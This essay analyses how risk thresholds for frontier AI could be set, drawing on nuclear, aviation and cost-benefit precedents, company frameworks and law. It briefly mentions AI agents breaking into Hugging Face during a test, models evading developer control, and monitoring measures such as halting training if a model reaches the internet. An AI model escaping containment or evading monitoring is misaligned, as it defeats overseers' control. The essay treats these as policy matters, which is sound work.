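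Under British nuclear regulation, a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above 10⁻⁴ (one in ten thousand) and "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁶. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Koessler and colleagues give both figures per plant-year, or for each year one plant operates. On that reading, someone who lives beside three plants could face three times the limit even though every plant complies. A limit on each person's total risk from the whole site would prevent this.

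The aviation figure looks 100,000 times stricter than the upper nuclear one, but it is per flight-hour and the nuclear figure is per year. Suppose every failure of the kind in the aviation guidance killed everyone on board. If such a failure occurred at the maximum allowed rate, a passenger who flies 100 hours a year would have a yearly chance of about 10⁻⁷ of dying from it, which is 1,000 times below the nuclear figure. For a pilot who flies 900 hours a year, the chance would be about 110 times below that figure. A developer who wants an AI system to be "as safe as an aircraft" would have to decide what corresponds to a flight-hour before making a meaningful comparison.

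One pair of values for severity *S* and probability *p* is often not enough. A company that allowed one loss of at least $1 million every ten years presumably wouldn't accept a $1 billion loss that often, but this limit alone doesn't rule it out. Koessler and colleagues report that thresholds with several pairs seem to be much more common than those with one. Regulators can also vary the limit according to who bears the risk. American oil and gas facilities, for example, have to meet stricter thresholds for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

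Some safety goals contain no probability. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life", which an engineer can check by going through the design one part at a time. A design could meet this goal even if two parts could fail together and kill someone, however likely that was.

### From an ability to a level of risk

To set a capability threshold by way of a risk threshold, a developer needs what Koessler and colleagues call a risk model, which traces the routes from an ability to a harm. Suppose the company with the coding assistant will accept at most one attack a year that costs $10 million or more. In tests, the assistant breaks into 40 per cent of a set of practice networks. To get from the test result to a number of attacks, the company has to make several assumptions:

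1. It has to assume how many people a year will try to use the assistant for such an attack.
2. Some of them will fail to get past the safeguards, and the company needs to know what share won't.
3. Practice networks may be easier or harder than real ones, so it has to convert 40 per cent into a chance of breaking into a real company.
4. Most break-ins cost less than $10 million, so it needs the share that cost more.
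5. If the limit is on marginal risk, it must also subtract the attacks that would have happened anyway.

All the figures are invented. Multiplying the first four quantities gives the expected number of costly attacks a year. Given the same test result, two analysts could reasonably disagree about each of these four quantities.

| | Optimistic analyst | Pessimistic analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 500 | 2,000 |
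| Share that get past the safeguards | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of then breaking into a real company | 10% | 30% |
| Share of break-ins that cost $10 million or more | 2% | 5% |
| Expected costly attacks per year | 0.05 | 6 |

The analysts differ by at most a factor of four on any one assumption, but their results differ by a factor of 120. One result is far below the limit and the other is six times above it. This sensitivity to assumptions is a good reason not to let a risk estimate decide a release by itself. It is also a reason to doubt a capability threshold, because anyone who chose it to limit risk must have relied on similar assumptions, even if they didn't write them down.

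The company can also run the calculation backwards. If *N* people try each year, a share *g* get past the safeguards, a share *h* of break-ins are costly and the limit is *L* attacks a year, then the chance *q* of breaking into a real company must satisfy

*q* ≤ *L* / (*N* × *g* × *h*).

If there are 1,000 attempts, 10 per cent get past the safeguards and 3 per cent of break-ins are costly, *q* can be at most one in three. The company could find the test score that corresponds to this chance and use that score as the capability threshold. If the number of attempts later doubled, the highest acceptable chance would fall to one in six, but the threshold in the company's documents would stay the same. A capability threshold therefore limits risk only while the assumptions behind it remain roughly true.

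If better safeguards let through 2 per cent of attempts instead of 10, even an assistant that broke into every company it attacked would cause 0.6 costly attacks a year, which is within the limit. A model above a capability threshold can therefore be acceptable if its safeguards are good enough. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate.

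### Thresholds that trigger a duty and thresholds that permit a release

A threshold can trigger a duty or set a limit that may not be exceeded. A British driver needs an extra licence for a lorry that weighs more than 3.5 tonnes. If a bridge has a limit of 18 tonnes, a heavier lorry may not cross it, whatever licence the driver has. Readers can easily mistake a threshold that triggers safeguards for one that limits what a company will release.

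OpenAI's capability levels trigger safeguard requirements. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 announcement of the framework still in use in September 2026, defines "High" capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model that has reached High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, it must also do this during development, even if it never plans to release the model. That extra duty makes sense for hacking, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

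OpenAI words its threshold for deployment as "sufficiently minimized" and gives no number for it. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend anything from approval to stronger protection, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A critic of the 2025 version complains in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The framework is fairly specific about when somebody has to argue that a model is safe, but vague about two parts of the complete safety claim, the limit *L* and the confidence *c*.

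OpenAI could reply that a number would have to come from risk estimates, and that a committee's judgment is better than an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of 120. That is a reasonable case for judgment, but the committee could still write down roughly how many serious attacks it would consider too many.

Reaching a threshold doesn't necessarily rule out release, as the first model to reach Critical shows. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction at each stage. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had reported only preliminary evidence of this. The designation required stronger safeguards during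 development and for release, but it didn't forbid release.

Certain extra duties don't apply to a model below a trigger, but that doesn't show the model is safe. A model that hasn't reached High in any category could still give users dangerous medical advice or delete their files.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 announcement two weeks later. On 18 November, OpenAI published safeguards for three stages: research, internal use and external release. It is unclear whether they are part of the rewrite. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI trains models in an environment without internet access and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop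 a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

The 35-second figure is a threshold for a safeguard rather than for a model. An inspector could check it with a stopwatch, unlike "sufficiently minimized". But whether it is short enough depends on how much damage a model could do in 35 seconds, and on how long it takes somebody to notice the problem and give the instruction.

### Thresholds in law

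Legislators often don't specify an acceptable probability of harm. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the EU's AI Act requires that the residual risk of "high-risk" AI systems (a legal category defined largely by what a system is for) be "judged to be acceptable". For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act calls for measures proportionate to the risks, taking account of their severity and probability. Neither provision gives a figure for acceptable risk. The only number is the compute threshold, which determines who has the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

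The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves developers to set their own thresholds. Under Measure 4.1, a company that signs the code must define tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though the company may add other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be one the model hasn't reached. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and must leave a safety margin. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, it may use other criteria. Two companies could therefore both comply while accepting very different amounts of risk.

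California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets numerical thresholds for severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of one of a few kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. In the form used above, *S* is either of those levels of harm, the unit is one incident, and *p* depends on how courts interpret "foreseeable and material".

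Because the definition requires a "single incident", it excludes the chatbot that causes 1,200 serious harms a week, each in a separate conversation, even though that chatbot would harm more than 60,000 people a year. The law is about catastrophes, and other laws deal with ordinary injuries, so this exclusion isn't a mistake. But a company that has assessed its "catastrophic risk" under the law has not assessed the total harm from its product. The definition is also a trigger that determines which risks large developers have to address in their published frameworks. It does not by itself ban any model.

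A draft federal bill that Anthropic was lobbying for in October 2026 uses similar figures for a different purpose, to limit when the government could block a model's release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, citing Politico, reports that the government could do so only if the model posed a risk of causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over the AI. An independent evaluator who found that such an event might be about to happen would have to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release. No other part of the government could order a halt.

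This is a threshold for permission, but release is the default. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at High stays unreleased until the company is satisfied with the safeguards, whereas under the draft the release goes ahead unless the government persuades a judge. The same uncertain evidence could therefore lead to opposite decisions. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing 51 people is "a risk" in ordinary English, so a judge would need either a value for *p* or wide discretion.

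Small differences in how people describe *S* can also change which incidents count. The Tom's Hardware headline refers to 50 deaths, while the article refers to people killed or injured. A cyberattack that put 60 patients in intensive care but killed none would meet the article's threshold but not the headline's.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a new quantity for capability thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for it in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) dates to 22 November. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

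Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of documents. Developers then test it on text they have kept out of the training data. If the model gives probability *p*₁ to the token that actually comes first, *p*₂ to the one that comes second, and so on for *n* tokens, then

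log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. OpenAI measures its models mainly on its own internal code. The third column below converts each score into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
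|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking" results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further "transformative" abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki argues that new abilities have tended to appear as perplexity fell, and that nobody knew beforehand which would appear at what level. A test for a known ability can miss an unknown one, but perplexity at least shows that a model has entered a range where surprises are likely. He also expects AI to speed up research on pretraining, possibly as soon as 2027, and doubts that research on monitoring will keep up.

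Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and not to go beyond it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. One example would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. The proposal thus combines a trigger (the limit) with a condition for permission to go further (the milestone). Altman and Brockman agree that the first condition should be about whether developers can monitor the model, and would use perplexity "alongside other evaluations". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki gave no first limit and no date. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, OpenAI also did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play.

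The most serious objection is that perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score could have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. It would also have encouraged developers to focus on the later stages of training, which the limit doesn't cover.

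Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Two models might predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, with the logarithms of their predicted probabilities adding up to −300 for each. If one company divides the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 400, the first model scores 1.0 and the second scores 0.75, which makes the second appear far more advanced. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead gives both the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested a measure of this kind, bits per byte, for comparisons between companies.

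Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible if companies cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. But few companies will want to hand their private code to a competitor, which is why outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, according to Infocom, citing TechCrunch. Publishing the test data would let outsiders check the figures, but developers could then train on it, deliberately or by accident.

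It also isn't certain that lower perplexity caused the new abilities. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics when the score reached about 0.76, but adds that everything else about them was improving at the same time. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits the test data is small. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

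Equal drops in perplexity may also reflect unequal gains in ability. Even a perfect model could not predict all text with certainty, so the score has a floor above zero, and Pachocki says nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.6, going from 0.99 to 0.97 would close about 5 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction, while going from 0.70 to 0.68 would close 20 per cent. Evenly spaced limits would then allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

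Despite these objections, Mowshowitz considers the measure highly useful, especially for following one company's models over time. Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity threshold would catch progress that comes from using compute more efficiently in pretraining. Tenobrus, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR commenting in a personal capacity, observed that much of the recent acceleration comes from more efficient use of compute.

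However, the measure does not fully serve one of Altman and Brockman's purposes. They want limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and would let the limits rise as human capabilities grow. A score of 0.70 on OpenAI's code doesn't show whether a model is slightly or vastly better than a human expert at planning a cyberattack. To set a limit relative to people, developers would have to test people and models on the same tasks, and would have to rely mostly on the "other evaluations".

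## How a threshold is justified and who sets it

Testing the coding assistant can't show whether the limit should be 10 extra intrusions a year rather than 1 or 100. Whether a risk is low depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, but whether it is worth taking also depends on what people get in return, what they would give up for a safer alternative and whether those at risk agreed to it. A heart operation with a 5 per cent chance of death may be worth it to a patient who would otherwise die within months, while a food dye with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a child isn't worth it if it only makes sweets a brighter red.

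### What people do and what they say

One way to justify a limit is to look at the risks that people already take. The engineer Chauncey Starr argued for this approach in 1969. People drive to work knowing that they might crash, so a regulator could treat the risk of driving as acceptable and set the limit for a new technology near it. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some regulators have looked at driving and other common activities. One advantage of using behaviour as evidence, rather than opinion, is that drivers put their own safety at risk when they choose to drive.

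But people can put up with a risk without accepting it, as when they drive only because there is no bus. Drivers at least choose when to travel, partly control the car and benefit from the journey, while a patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack does none of these things. And if a country's roads are dangerous because its government neglected them, Starr's approach would make the resulting level of risk a standard for other technologies.

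Another way is to ask people what risks they would accept, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues did in 1978. A survey can cover a technology with no track record, and it can show whether people think a risk is fair, which their behaviour doesn't reveal. But respondents don't have to live with the trade-offs in their answers, so they can demand both almost no risk and low prices. Few people also have an intuitive sense of the difference between a risk of one in a million and one in ten million. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that people may tolerate different risks if asked about quality of life rather than the number of deaths.

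American nuclear regulators used a public consultation when they set their safety goals. A consultation gives people more time to consider the trade-offs, but those who take part may not be representative of those who would bear the risk.

### Limits copied from other industries

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have reviewed the limits in other industries or countries and copied them. Copying saves work, because the regulator doesn't have to repeat an argument that others have already had. It also promotes consistency, since there is no obvious reason why a death from one technology should count for less than a death from another. Many regulators now limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year.

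The yearly probability that regulators allow for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. For the transport of dangerous substances, a British regulator considers one in ten thousand unacceptable and one in a million acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, a Swiss office sets the same two limits at one in a billion and one in 100 billion. A yearly probability of one in ten million would therefore be acceptable under the British limits but 100 times the level the Swiss office considers unacceptable, and an AI developer who wanted to follow precedent could choose either set of limits.

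A copied threshold can also allow a different amount of risk if it covers a different set of harms. The American space industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch. It replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which allows about the same total. If an AI developer applied the new figure separately to biological, chemical and computer attacks, it would allow three times as much total risk as the rule it copied.

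A deeper problem is that people accept a risk partly because of the benefits it brings. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, which was reasonable because both produce electricity. Koessler and colleagues doubt that any industry offers benefits comparable with those of AI, and suggest that regulators may have to weigh AI's costs and benefits directly.

### A small cost-benefit case

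Cost-benefit analysis means converting harms and benefits to the same units, usually money, and choosing the option with the highest net benefit. In an example with invented numbers, the coding assistant is worth £50 million a year to the company and its customers. It also leads to 6 extra intrusions a year, each costing the victim £5 million. One safeguard would cost £8 million a year and prevent 4 of them. Adding a second would cost another £12 million a year and prevent 1 more. The victims are hospitals and small firms that don't use the assistant.

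| Option | Intrusions per year | Gain to company and customers | Loss to victims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Release without either safeguard | 6 | £50 million | £30 million | £20 million |
| Release with the first safeguard | 2 | £42 million | £10 million | £32 million |
| Release with both | 1 | £30 million | £5 million | £25 million |

The total is highest with only the first safeguard, so the limit under this analysis is 2 intrusions a year. Lowering it to 1 would cost £12 million and prevent £5 million of damage.

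This answer gives each pound gained or lost the same weight, no matter whose it is. If the company looks only at what it and its customers gain, it will release the assistant without either safeguard. The hospitals and small firms would prefer no release. All three answers follow correctly from the same table.

One remedy is to make the company compensate victims in full. Its gain would then equal the figure in the last column, and it would choose the first safeguard out of self-interest. But a hospital may not be able to show that its attacker used this assistant, and nobody can compensate a patient who has died.

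The analyst could instead give the victims' losses more weight because the victims are poorer or never agreed to the risk. If each pound they lose counts for more than £2.40 of gain, the second safeguard becomes worthwhile and the limit falls to 1 intrusion. If it counts for more than £6, the company should not release the assistant. An economist can calculate the result of each weight, but choosing the weight is a question of fairness.

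Even without this question, the numbers are hard to obtain. Koessler and colleagues report that few regulators seem to have set limits by systematic cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators are an exception. They worked out how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks and applied the same ratio to ships. They estimated the benefits from company revenues, which would work badly for AI because revenue may not reflect benefits such as advances in basic science.

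Adding up expected losses also treats one accident with 1,000 deaths the same as 1,000 accidents with one death each. Some regulators deliberately give large accidents more weight. The Dutch nuclear regulator allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths but only 1 in 10 million for one with 100 deaths, so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times less likely.

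### As low as reasonably practicable

A company below its limit has no reason to reduce the risk further, even if it could do so cheaply. Since the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, British law has dealt with this by requiring companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A company can typically stop only when the cost of a further safeguard would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

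The word "grossly" makes this stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The second safeguard costs 2.4 times as much as the damage it prevents. That rules it out in the table above, but an inspector might still require it. In effect, the rule gives an unspecified amount of extra weight to the people at risk. Two inspectors could easily disagree about whether 2.4 times is gross, and critics have called the principle vague. They also say it encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation.

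A worse flaw is that the principle, on its own, requires a company to make reasonable efforts to reduce risk but doesn't limit the risk that remains. If nobody knew an affordable way to make a very dangerous model safer, the model would already count as being as safe as reasonably practicable. Many industries therefore combine the principle with an upper limit on risk that applies whatever the cost of meeting it, as British nuclear regulation does.

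### Arguments over risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues want AI developers to start experimenting with explicit risk thresholds now. One reason is that a company that has just trained an expensive model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it measures is acceptable, and a limit set in advance makes that harder. A limit also ties the risk estimate to a decision, so the company is less likely to ignore it.

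Limits on risk can also use the same units for different dangers. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology might, without noticing, allow 10 expected deaths a year from one and 0.1 from the other. It would then probably save more lives by moving some of its safety budget to the first danger. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that the company could discover this from the estimates without setting a limit. A limit on risk also lets developers replace a safeguard with a better or cheaper one. But the regulator has to check each company's estimates, and may need to make its own.

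Their main worry is the quality of those estimates. There have been few AI incidents, so the numbers come mostly from models and expert judgment. The relevant information is also divided, since companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about hostile groups and weaknesses in the country's defences.

A fixed limit may also just shift a company's motivated reasoning from deciding how much risk is acceptable to estimating the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and dividing up the work. For a biological attack, separate experts could estimate a model's effect on the idea, the acquisition of the agent, its "magnification", its formulation and its release. This makes it harder for any one expert to skew the result, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. If the total is the product of five estimates and each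 is too low by a factor of 2, the total will be too low by a factor of 32.

Some people object that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its producer to foresee or answer for them all. Koessler and colleagues consider this a valid concern, but point out that courts face it too and don't hold people responsible for everything they cause. A regulator could likewise specify which harms count. Limits on developers seem most justified to them when a single event could do great damage and no other company further down the supply chain could be held accountable.

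People also disagree about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be when the facts are uncertain. But whenever companies release a model, they already take a position on these questions, usually without stating it. Koessler and colleagues see the difficulty as a reason to start the discussion early.

They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, both when used indirectly, to set capability thresholds, and when used directly, with a company comparing the threshold with a risk estimate before a large training run or a release. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the decision, or carry out further tests with outsiders.

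This advice is sensible given how unreliable the estimates are, but it removes some of the constraint on companies. A company could keep a capability threshold that its own estimate suggests is too lax by arguing that the ability is very useful or the estimate is doubtful. A company that simply wanted to release the model would give the same reasons. Requiring companies to notify a regulator would help, because they would have to convince someone who doesn't profit from the release.

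### Placing the burden of proof on developers

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator list the categories of risk and set a limit for each. Before developing or deploying a high-risk system, a company would have to show that its activities keep each risk below its limit. The evidence could concern the model's outputs, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security and emergency plans. Regulators already require something similar for nuclear reactors and infants' cribs.

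If the evidence is inconclusive, the draft American bill would let a release go ahead by default, while affirmative safety would require the developer to wait.

Wasil and colleagues offer, as illustrations, limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for a large increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society hasn't prepared for. Their table gives no time period, so it is unclear whether each limit applies per year or in total.

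The limits also add up across categories and developers. A developer who reached the limit in all eight categories could have up to about a 1 in 450 chance of causing at least one of the harms. Nearly all of that risk comes from the two loosest limits, for economic shock and for an unprecedented concentration of power. With ten such developers, the figure could rise to about 1 in 45. A regulator who wanted to limit the danger to society would also need to cap the total risk and divide it between companies.

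Koessler and colleagues would presumably consider such a strict rule premature. If two reasonable analysts can differ by a factor of 120, as in the calculation of costly attacks above, a sceptical regulator could refuse almost every application and a trusting one could approve almost all of them. Wasil and colleagues treat poor understanding of a system as itself a source of risk. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who warned in discussing the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that the absence of a catastrophe on earlier flights with unexpected erosion did not guarantee that the next flight would be safe.

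Waiting can also do harm, for example if a delayed model would have helped to find a cure. Deciding who bears the burden of proof therefore partly means deciding whether to risk blocking a system that is safe enough or releasing one that is not. Placing the burden on the developer makes most sense when releasing an unsafe system would be much worse than blocking a safe one, and could not be reversed.

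### Risks that no benefit would justify

Raman and colleagues propose thresholds for "intolerable" risks. Besides weapons and loss of control, these include severe harm to human rights, large-scale discrimination and unwelcome changes to a society's values, whether they come from one catastrophe or build up gradually. Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and see no benefit that would justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them.

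Taken literally, this would forbid too much, because almost any research on viruses has some tiny chance of causing a disaster. An absolute limit makes sense only after somebody has decided how likely a given harm must be before it is intolerable, and that decision involves benefits. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues say that regulators should always consider benefits when they define a limit, even if nobody may later appeal to those benefits to justify exceeding it. Raman and colleagues also ask regulators for guidance on weighing risks and benefits for risks that have not reached the intolerable level.

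In practice, they would set thresholds well before the point of disaster and settle for "good, not perfect" ones. A developer should act when a model gives a substantial increase in risk, without waiting for a severe one. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the line would be a model that is substantially more useful to an attacker than internet archives, scientific papers and technical manuals. If a developer plans to publish the weights, the threshold might be halfway to the ability of a human expert. (Somebody would have to define "halfway", which is not obvious for a skill like designing a toxin.)

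They don't want thresholds so low that any detectable improvement would cross them, partly because that would discourage developers from looking for small improvements. Some thresholds would require only stronger safeguards, not a halt.

Early thresholds will produce false alarms. A novice who learns how to make a chemical weapon may pose a tolerable risk if he has almost no chance of obtaining the materials. Raman and colleagues would still set the threshold conservatively, because nobody can estimate that chance reliably. The burden would fall partly on chemists and biologists whose legitimate questions go unanswered.

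They also want some thresholds to be set without regard to safeguards. In February 2025, they considered virtually all safeguards against dangerous abilities unreliable or easy to bypass. That is less true of hosted models now, as the testing of Fable 5 suggests, but it remains a good reason for caution about published weights.

### Who may accept a risk for others

An AI developer can't get consent from everyone whose hospital, bank or power supply an attacker might target, so someone has to accept or refuse the risk on their behalf. At present, developers mostly make that decision themselves. The EU's code of practice, for instance, lets companies define their own risk tiers.

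In October 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta told a committee of British MPs how they use this freedom. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* quotes Anthropic's representative as saying of its deployed models, "we think they are safe and we have mitigations in place". OpenAI's representative said the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed enough. The decision is evidence that a developer's own standard can stop a release, but neither the MPs nor the public had any say in what counted as "enough". According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the hearings showed that companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

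The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, the first of which is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". It concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to delay or prohibit a deployment.

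Under this arrangement, the institute would advise on how large a risk is, and ministers would decide whether it is worth taking. A minister who had to choose a number would still need a way to justify it, and the same objections to each method would apply.

The main argument for having government set the threshold is that the harm falls largely on people outside the company, so the company has poor incentives when setting the limit. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators more legitimate for this reason. Developers know more about their models, which is a reason to make them provide evidence but doesn't give them the authority to accept a risk for other people. Raman and colleagues likewise say that industry should not set the limits alone. They cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51 and 78 per cent agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

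But governments have their own interests. The committee calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, so a minister might also be tempted to set a lax limit. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, though this protects a majority better than a minority. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* warns that the risks are particularly acute for minoritised communities, and a government could win an election while leaving them to bear most of the harm. Rights that apply regardless of the total benefit would give these communities some protection.

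A national government also can't consent for people abroad. American nuclear regulators consider the population within 50 miles of a power plant, but a cyberattack can hit any country. Raman and colleagues add that damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poorer one. Britain also faces risks from abroad, because American and Chinese companies outside its jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Even a strict British limit would do little against an attacker in another country who uses a model legal there.

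The British government had not adopted the committee's plan by the end of November. In September, the AI minister had told the committee in a letter only that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). At the end of November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the four guardrails on which he wants international agreement: human control over AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. None specifies how much risk is acceptable, though the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

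## How strongly evidence can support the claim

Suppose a government decides that the coding assistant may wipe a user's files in at most one session per thousand. The company runs 300 test sessions and loses no files. An assistant that wiped files in one session per 200, five times the limit, would still complete 300 sessions without a failure about 22 per cent of the time. The test result is therefore compatible with both meeting the limit and far exceeding it.

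Somebody has to set the confidence level, *c* in the complete safety claim, by deciding how unlikely such a lucky run must be before the company may claim to have met the limit. Without a set level, one company could claim success after 300 sessions and another only after 30,000. The level cannot be set at certainty. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) notes that safety engineering always assumes human fallibility, so no step of it can deliver certainty.

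### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of a failure in one trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

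*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. The company's 300 clean sessions support a limit of one in 100, and it would need 3,000 clean sessions to support a limit of one in 1,000. The 3 comes from choosing 95 per cent confidence, and other confidence levels give other numbers.

| Confidence level | Clean sessions needed to support one in a thousand | What 3,000 clean sessions support |
|---|---|---|
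| 50% | About 690 | 1 in 4,300 |
| 95% | About 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | About 4,600 | 1 in 650 |
| 99.9% | About 6,900 | 1 in 430 |

A single failure increases the amount of testing needed to support the claim. If the assistant wiped one user's files during the tests, the company would need about 4,740 sessions in all, instead of 3,000, to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

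Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because 3/*n* is an upper bound and the true rate may be zero. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 3,000 sessions involved a database, the company has shown only that the assistant fails in at most about one database session in ten.

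People often mistake "95 per cent confidence" for a 95 per cent chance that the system meets the limit. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 assistants for 3,000 sessions each. A hundred never fail, and the other 900 fail slightly more often than the limit allows. The first hundred will all have a clean record, but so will about 45 of the others. Nearly a third of the assistants with a clean record would exceed the limit, although every test met the 95 per cent standard. A company that keeps testing new versions until one has a clean run creates the same problem.

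### A billion hours and 275 million miles

It would take 3 billion failure-free flight-hours to support a claim that an aircraft meets the American limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would need 60 years. Manufacturers can't wait that long, so they get most of their confidence from the design.

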